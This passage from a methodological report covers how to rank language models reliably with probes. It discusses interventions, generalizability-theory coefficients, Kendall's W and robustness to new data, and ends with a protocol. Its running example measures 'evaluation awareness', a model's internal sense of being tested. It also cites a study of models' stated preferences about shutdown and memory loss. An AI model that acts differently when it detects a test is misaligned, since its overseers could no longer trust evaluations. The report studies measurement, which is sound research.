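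Interventions can also mislead, by missing information that a model uses. Suppose a model represents the subject with two numbers, both positive if it is plural and both negative if it is singular, and the later layers choose the plural verb if their sum is above zero. Setting either number to 0 then leaves the verb unchanged, although the model uses both. An intervention can also wrongly suggest that a model uses some information, because a large enough change to a representation will disrupt the output whatever information it removes. Researchers can check for this by making a random change of the same size.

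The review by Graichen and colleagues describes an experiment by Ferrando and Costa-Jussà on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. Ferrando and Costa-Jussà identified the components that handle subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. When they pushed the activity of those components on Spanish sentences in the direction found for English, the model switched between singular and plural verbs. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses that direction than a high probe score would be. Only 19% of the studies in the review included any intervention.

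Agarwal and colleagues argue that their negative result makes it moot whether models use their syntax trees, since there is no correlation left to explain. I don't think this follows, because their regression compares models with each other, while an intervention tests what happens inside one model. If every model relied on its trees to choose verbs, but some stored them in a form that is harder to decode with a linear probe, probe scores would differ between models while behaviour stayed the same. The regression would then show no correlation, even though erasing the trees would ruin every model's grammar.

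However, interventions haven't yet produced a dependable way to compare models. Agarwal and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which Tucker, Qian and Levy altered representations to remove information that a probe had identified. This changed the models' output predictably, but the effects were not robust across models or probes.

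## What a comparison needs to hold across probes

Interventions can't yet rank models dependably, so most comparisons still rely on scores from probes and behavioural tests. When those scores disagree, researchers should average over choices that are interchangeable versions of one question, such as two wordings of a prompt that announces a test. They should report results separately if the choices lead to different questions. For example, UUAS measures whether a probe finds the links in a tree, while DSpr measures whether it gets the distances in the right order.

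### Which choices are interchangeable

A choice is interchangeable if swapping it for another would leave the claim unchanged. The claim that larger models are better at recognising tests isn't limited to prompts that mention an oversight team, so another description of a test should work equally well. But UUAS and DSpr aren't interchangeable, and their average wouldn't support any clear claim about trees.

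Educational researchers face the same problem when they mark essays. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang, 2025) analyses 419 texts by schoolchildren, each marked by the same two raters on eight scales, including spelling and organization. The raters stand in for all the trained raters who might have marked the texts, which makes them a "random facet". The scales are a "fixed facet" if they cover everything the researcher wants to measure. Huebner and colleagues explain that the researcher can then analyse each scale separately.

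No formula determines which choices are interchangeable. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025) leaves that decision to the investigator. One investigator might accept only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters, while another might accept a wider group. For probes, layers are interchangeable if the claim is about the model as a whole, but not if it is about where the model stores something.

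### Splitting the variance in scores

Generalizability theory estimates how much each choice matters. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, credits the theory to Cronbach and colleagues (1972) and considers estimating several sources of error at once one of its main achievements.

For a probe that uses wrappers, the pairs of prompt framings that define a direction, the theory treats each score as a sum:

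score = overall average + model + wrapper + texts + (model × wrapper) + (model × texts) + (wrapper × texts) + remainder.

As in the simpler formula earlier, only the interactions with the model and the remainder can distort a ranking. Noël uses the standard coefficient for rankings:

*Eρ*² = *σ*²(m) / [*σ*²(m) + *σ*²(mw)/*k* + *σ*²(mi)/*n* + *σ*²(res)/(*kn*)].

- *σ*²(m) is the variance between the models' long-run averages, over all the wrappers and texts that might have been used.
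- *σ*²(mw) is the variance that arises because models respond differently to different wrappers.
- *σ*²(mi) is the same for different test items, here blocks of texts.
- *σ*²(res) is the remaining variance.
- *k* is the number of wrappers and *n* the number of blocks over which the researcher averages.

The coefficient is the share of the variance in the models' observed scores that reflects stable differences between them. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.80 is a conventional target. A related coefficient, Φ, also counts as error the terms that shift all models equally. It suits claims about a model's absolute score, such as "this model scores above 0.7".

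The estimates come from comparing how much scores vary with how much interaction alone would make them vary. In the earlier invented example, model A scored 40 and 46 under two methods and model B scored 34 and 48. Their averages, 43 and 41, have a variance of 2. The estimated interaction variance is 16, and averaging over two methods halves it, so we would expect the averages to have a variance of about 8 even if the models were equally good. The estimate for *σ*²(m) is 2 − 8 = −6, and negative estimates are usually replaced with zero. Model A's average lead of 2 points is therefore no evidence that A is better.

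### Why more test texts barely help

The models account for only 0.8% of the variance in Noël's Qwen2.5 experiment, but this slightly understates how well the probe ranks them, because roughly a third of the total variance comes from effects that shift all the models equally. The coefficient excludes that part and is still only 0.018 for a single wrapper. It would approach 0.021 with an unlimited number of test texts, and 0.541 with an unlimited number of wrappers.

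Four relative variances reproduce the published coefficients if every score uses all 400 test texts, which Noël divided into four blocks. If the variance between models is 1, the other three are about 46 for model and wrapper, 3.4 for model and texts, and 31 for the remainder.

| Wrappers | Blocks of texts | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 46 + 3.4/4 + 31/4 = 54.6 | 0.018 |
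| 1 | Endless | 46 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.6 + 0.85 + 0.78 = 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Endless | 4 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Adding more texts shrinks only the small terms and leaves the 46 unchanged. Most studies of evaluation awareness score hundreds of texts with one wrapper, which is the opposite of the design the table supports.

The same variances give a very different answer if the claim is only about one wrapper. Huebner and colleagues explain that when a facet is fixed, its interaction with the people or models being compared counts as part of what the researcher measures instead of as error. The coefficient for one wrapper and four blocks is then (1 + 46)/(1 + 46 + 8.6), or about 0.85. A single-wrapper study can therefore rank models reliably on their response to that wrapper, but it provides almost no information about how they would rank under another.

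### How many prompts are enough

Noël gives several answers to the question of how many wrappers a study needs to reach 0.80. They differ because they rest on different assumptions:

| Assumption | Wrappers needed |
|---|---|
| Variances as measured on the four Qwen2.5 models | No number is enough |
| True differences between models as large as the published scores suggest | About 9 |
| The two passages in each wrapper treated as separate choices | 56 evaluation passages |
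| Variances as measured on four OLMo-2 models | 10 |

No number of wrappers is enough in the first row if the test set stays the same size. To reach 0.80, the error can be at most 0.25 times the variance between models, and the interaction with the texts alone contributes 0.85 times that variance. With ten times as many texts, the relative variances above imply that about 280 wrappers would be enough.

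The figure of 9 is too favorable to the probes. The published scores of the four models span 0.102, but they came from one wrapper, so their spread includes the interaction that a researcher would want to average away. The models' averages over the 36 wrappers span only 0.023.

The figure of 56 takes into account that the 36 wrappers contain only six different descriptions of a test. If models respond differently to those descriptions, pairing each one with more deployment passages won't average out the difference. Noël found that treating the wrappers as 36 unrelated prompts more than doubled the coefficient for the full design. The models' interaction with the evaluation passages was an estimated 7.4 times as large as their interaction with the deployment passages, though the interval runs from 1.03 to 52.8. The calculation behind the 56 must use different error terms from the first row,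 because 0.80 is unreachable in that row.

The OLMo-2 result is more encouraging because it relies on measured differences between models. It is also a reason not to apply a number from one model family to another.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the same theory to models' preferences. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, using five prompt formats. Three models gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. For the other five, the coefficient for how a model ranks the outcomes was 0.348 when averaged over the five formats. At that value, the error is 1.87 times the stable variance, so with one format it would be about 9.4 times. Reducing the error to a quarter of the stable variance takes 9.4/0.25, or about 38 formats, which is Hung's estimate.

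It is less clear whether anyone should average over 38 formats. In one of Hung's formats, the model chooses between two outcomes, and in another it gives an exchange rate between them. If these measure different things, the low coefficient shows only that Hung combined different questions, and reporting each format separately would fix that.

### The coefficient is uncertain too

Four models are very few for estimating the variance between models. Noël repeated the analysis on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. With one wrapper and one block of texts, the coefficient was 0.012 for Qwen2.5, 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2. All three are far below 0.80, though the exact values are uncertain.

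*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares five models on four safety benchmarks, running each benchmark with four scaffolds (the software and instructions placed around a model). The coefficient is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be useless or very good. Doubling the number of scaffolds and tripling the number of benchmarks would raise the estimate to 0.51.

The choice of models can also raise the coefficient without improving the measurement. In a separate analysis of seven models from three families, Noël's coefficient for comparing families with one wrapper was 0.00002. Adding three SmolLM2 models raised it to 0.640. All three have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the variance between families grew partly because the families now differed more in size. Noël rightly declined to report 0.640 as the probe's reliability. A study can get a high coefficient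 by including models that are easy to tell apart, even if the probe can't rank the close rivals people care about.

### A check on rank agreement

Kendall's *W* is a simpler check that requires no estimates of variance. Each method ranks the models, and the ranks for each model are added up. If the methods agree, one model collects all the low ranks and another all the high ones, so the sums differ as much as possible. If they don't, the sums are similar. For *r* rankings of *N* models,

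*W* = 12*S* / [*r*²(*N*³ − *N*)],

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. *W* is 1 if all the rankings are the same and 0 if all the sums are equal.

Suppose three prompts rank models A, B and C as follows:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

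The average sum is 6, so *S* is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and *W* is 96/216, or 0.44. This is weaker agreement than it may sound, because *W* can't be negative and can be above zero even when the rankings disagree. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings, (*rW* − 1)/(*r* − 1), is only 0.17.

For the four Qwen2.5 models under 36 wrappers, Noël found a *W* of 0.066. By the same conversion, the average correlation between two wrappers' rankings is about 0.04. In simulated experiments of the same shape where the models differed, the median *W* was 0.740. Noël points out that *W* isn't independent evidence, because it depends on the same interaction between model and wrapper as the coefficient, but any reader with a table of scores can compute it.

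Prompt wording also matters when researchers score a model's answers instead of its representations. According to *GYROval* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues found a *W* below 0.55 across prompt templates on 10 of 25 benchmark tasks. On 15 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrased prompts ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. With many paraphrases, the worst pair can disagree strongly by chance, so the count of 15 is weaker evidence than it seems.

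### Choices that publications leave out

Researchers can only vary the choices they know about. Noël wrote 12 versions of the evaluation-awareness pipeline, all consistent with the published description. They differed in details such as which layers to search, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts, and which invisible characters end each line.

These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single source. Even a shift that affects all models equally would mislead a reader who compared scores from different publications. The details seem to change rankings too. For the full design, the coefficient was 0.526 with the pipeline held fixed and 0.041 when the claim had to cover other versions of it. Publishing the code lets others repeat the same choices, but someone still has to run the alternatives to find out whether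 the ranking depends on them.

### Making two methods agree

When two probing methods should give the same result but don't, the difference may come from an error that a control can remove, so averaging the results isn't the only option.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, tried this on two ways of ranking the attention heads in BERT and RoBERTa. Both take one word in a grammatical relation, such as a verb, and look for the other, such as its subject. One method scores each word by how strongly it attends to the verb. The other hides the verb and scores each word by how much its attention changes. A head ranks highly if the correct word is often among its three top-scoring words.

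Ma and colleagues suspected that many high-ranking heads were just linking words that often occur together. They built two control sets to find these heads. In one, they changed a word's form to make the sentence ungrammatical, for example by replacing "introduced" with "introduction". In the other, they paired the verb with an unrelated word and labelled the pair as if it were a subject and verb. Heads that did well on these sets moved down the ranking.

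Without the controls, the rank correlation between the two methods was never above 0.38 for BERT or 0.49 for RoBERTa. Adding them raised it by at least 0.10 for BERT and 0.14 for RoBERTa, and often by much more. The rankings also became more consistent across sentences of different lengths and structures, with correlations between them ranging from 0.22 to 0.38 without controls and from 0.75 to 0.96 with both.

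Two methods can agree because they share an error, so applying the same controls to both might make their rankings more alike without making them more accurate. Ma and colleagues replaced words in the test sentences with others that seldom occur beside the verb, so a head couldn't succeed by relying on familiar pairs. Heads chosen with the controls found the right word more often than heads chosen without them, by 9.2 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa. The controls therefore seem to have made the rankings better as well as more alike.

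This experiment ranked heads within a model, so it doesn't show that the controls would also stabilise a ranking of models. Ma and colleagues compared only attention-based methods because they thought results from different families of probes couldn't be meaningfully compared. In this report's terms, they treated methods within a family as interchangeable, and methods from different families as ways to answer different questions.

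### Many datasets and one kind of probe

*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024), the largest effort to rank language models by probing, varies the data far more than the probe. It tested 59 models on 208 datasets covering word forms, syntax, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. A model's score is the share of comparisons with other models that it wins, averaged over the datasets.

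*Holmes* reviewed 274 earlier studies and found very little overlap in the models and tasks they covered. Only three models had been tested on more than 20% of the tasks, and part-of-speech tagging was the only task tested on more than 20% of the models. A ranking assembled from those studies would mostly compare different models on different tasks. *Holmes* fixes this by giving every model the same tests.

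Every score in Waldis and colleagues' study comes from a linear probe on the model's last layer. They trained each probe with five random seeds and found an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.07 for rewording prompts in Mizrahi and colleagues' work. They took this as a sign that probing is more reliable than prompting. But rewording a prompt changes the method, which a new seed does not, so a fair comparison would set the effect of rewording against the effect of changing the layer or the type of probe.

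The restriction matters for one of the main findings. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, those that use the context on both sides of a word won 52% of their comparisons, while left-to-right models won 21%. Waldis and colleagues attribute this to the missing right-hand context. The choice of the last layer may also contribute, since GPT-2 compared badly with other models at high layers in Kim and colleagues' study. The 31-point gap might well remain at another layer, but we can't tell from *Holmes* how large it would be.

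Waldis and colleagues checked their probes with random-label controls and description length. To save computing time, they ran the random-label check only on models with 10 to 200 million parameters, and they averaged the results over models. Such averages show that the probes work in general, but not whether the controls would change the order of two particular models.

*Holmes* also compares its ranking on BLiMP with one from prompting and finds a Kendall correlation of 0.05. This is weak evidence that the two approaches conflict, because most of the prompted scores were below chance and a ranking based on them may be mostly noise.

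### Rankings on new data

A ranking should also hold when the probe is trained on different data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct, then tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. Their score is 1 if the probe orders the answers perfectly from least to most reliable, 0 if its order is no better than random, and negative if it is worse than random.

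The table shows results for two of their probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three sets of short-answer questions. One probe uses representations from a middle layer, and the other, called Uhead, relies on attention.

| Training data | Llama, middle layer | Gemma, middle layer | Llama, Uhead | Gemma, Uhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
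| Many datasets, but not the test one | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.11 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Llama leads in every row with the middle-layer probe, so its lead holds across these changes in training data. With Uhead, Gemma leads in three rows and Llama in two. Someone who tested only on familiar data would see small gaps with both probes and could not tell which ranking was stable.

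Testing a probe on the dataset it was trained on can also understate how much the layer matters. On Llama, moving the first probe from a middle layer to the top one lowered its score from 0.63 to 0.54 on its training dataset. When the probe was trained on different tasks, the same move lowered its score from 0.35 to −0.14.

A ranking that holds on new data may still change under a simple baseline. The probability that a model gives its own answer, used without a probe, scores 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma, which puts Gemma ahead. This baseline also beats almost every probe on short answers when the training data differ from the test data. So the middle-layer probe supports a narrow claim about what a probe can read from a middle layer, not the broader claim that Llama's answers are easier to check in practice.

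Stacey and colleagues found that no two of the earlier studies they surveyed tested on the same combination of new datasets. They recommend reusing existing test sets, covering both small and large changes in the data, and publishing the settings where a probe fails.

### A protocol for comparing models

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. **Name the claim.** "A linear probe recovers more dependency links from BERT than from GPT-2" is a claim that an experiment can test. "BERT knows more syntax" needs evidence from several kinds of measurement.
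2. **List the interchangeable choices.** Include the wording of prompts, the random seeds and the small decisions in the code. Do this before seeing any scores, and set aside the choices that would change the claim.
3. **Cross the choices with the models.** Run every model with every option. If a prompt has two parts, vary both. Choosing the best setting for each model is fine if the claim is about each model at its best, but the search must then be equally wide for all of them.
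4. **Run matched baselines.** Give each baseline the same search over layers and the same data as the real probe. An untrained copy suits a trained probe, a direction without content suits a difference of means, and a reversed language suits a method that builds trees.
5. **Report every score with its uncertainty.** An average alone hides the interaction. The uncertainty should cover the choice of method as well as the choice of test texts.
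6. **Claim a ranking only where it holds.** If model A leads on UUAS and model B on DSpr, report both results. If the order changes with the wording of a prompt, the models are unranked.

For two models, the easiest way to follow the fifth step is to calculate one model's lead over the other under each method. Under the three wrappers that shared an evaluation passage, the 7B Qwen2.5 model's lead over the 0.5B model was 0.047, −0.028 and −0.054. These leads average −0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.052 and a standard error of 0.052/√3 = 0.030. The average is much smaller in magnitude than its standard error, so these results give no reason to rank either model first. Noël picked the wrappers to show a contrast, so this example only illustrates the calculation.

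Baselines need some care in the fourth step because they can raise the coefficient without necessarily improving the measurement. When Noël measured each score relative to directions without content, the coefficient for seven models rose from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below their baselines on average, so part of the reliable difference between models was how far a model's direction fell short of a meaningless one. A high coefficient shows that a difference between models is stable, and the baseline helps show whether that difference is relevant to the claim.

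### What it costs

The compute required depends on whether the probe needs training. Noël ran the main experiment, with 36 wrappers and ten models, in about six hours on one consumer graphics card. When an experiment takes so little compute, there is little excuse for using a single prompt. Stacey and colleagues needed more than 10,000 GPU-hours for their 2,000 trained probes, and they offer a smaller version with three test datasets because few others could repeat the whole study.

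*Holmes* lies in between. A 70-billion-parameter model takes about six GPU-days to process the texts and two more to train the probes. A second type of probe could reuse the stored representations, so it might add only a couple of days. New prompts take more compute for a model of this size because it has to process every text again. Waldis and colleagues offer a reduced version that needs about 3% of the compute and usually moves a model by no more than one or two places in the ranking.

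### Poor probes in the average

Averaging scores across probes can hide a real difference between models if some of the probes are poor. Suppose a good probe scores model A at 60 and model B at 50, while two poor probes score both models at 20. Averaging all three cuts A's lead from 10 points to 3.3, even though the poor probes provide no evidence against it. Adding more poor probes would shrink the lead further.

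The protocol lets researchers leave out probes that don't work. As Brennan points out, the investigator decides which conditions to admit. Researchers can require every probe to beat its matched baseline on at least one model and drop those that fail, but they have to set this rule in advance, and it can't depend on which model wins. They can also score each model with the probe that suits it best, as Immer and colleagues did with the Bayesian evidence, though the claim is then about each model's best case.

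Noël's work shows why the rule should be set before seeing the data. An early version of the analysis required the direction of a wrapper's trend to agree across two halves of the test texts at least 75% of the time, but it agreed only 70% of the time. Noël then tested only the wrappers with the steepest trends. These passed, but Noël later dropped the test because the threshold had been chosen after seeing the data. Noël had also recommended leaving out the first and last layers, where probes behave differently. In a check on wrappers held back for the purpose, leaving out those layers could have changed the coefficient by anything from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the advice.

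Reporting every score also answers much of the objection. In the invented example, a reader who sees 60 and 50 beside two pairs of 20s can tell that the models differ on one probe and tie on the other two. If those other two probes had put B ahead by 10 points and had beaten their baselines, dropping them would be much harder to justify.
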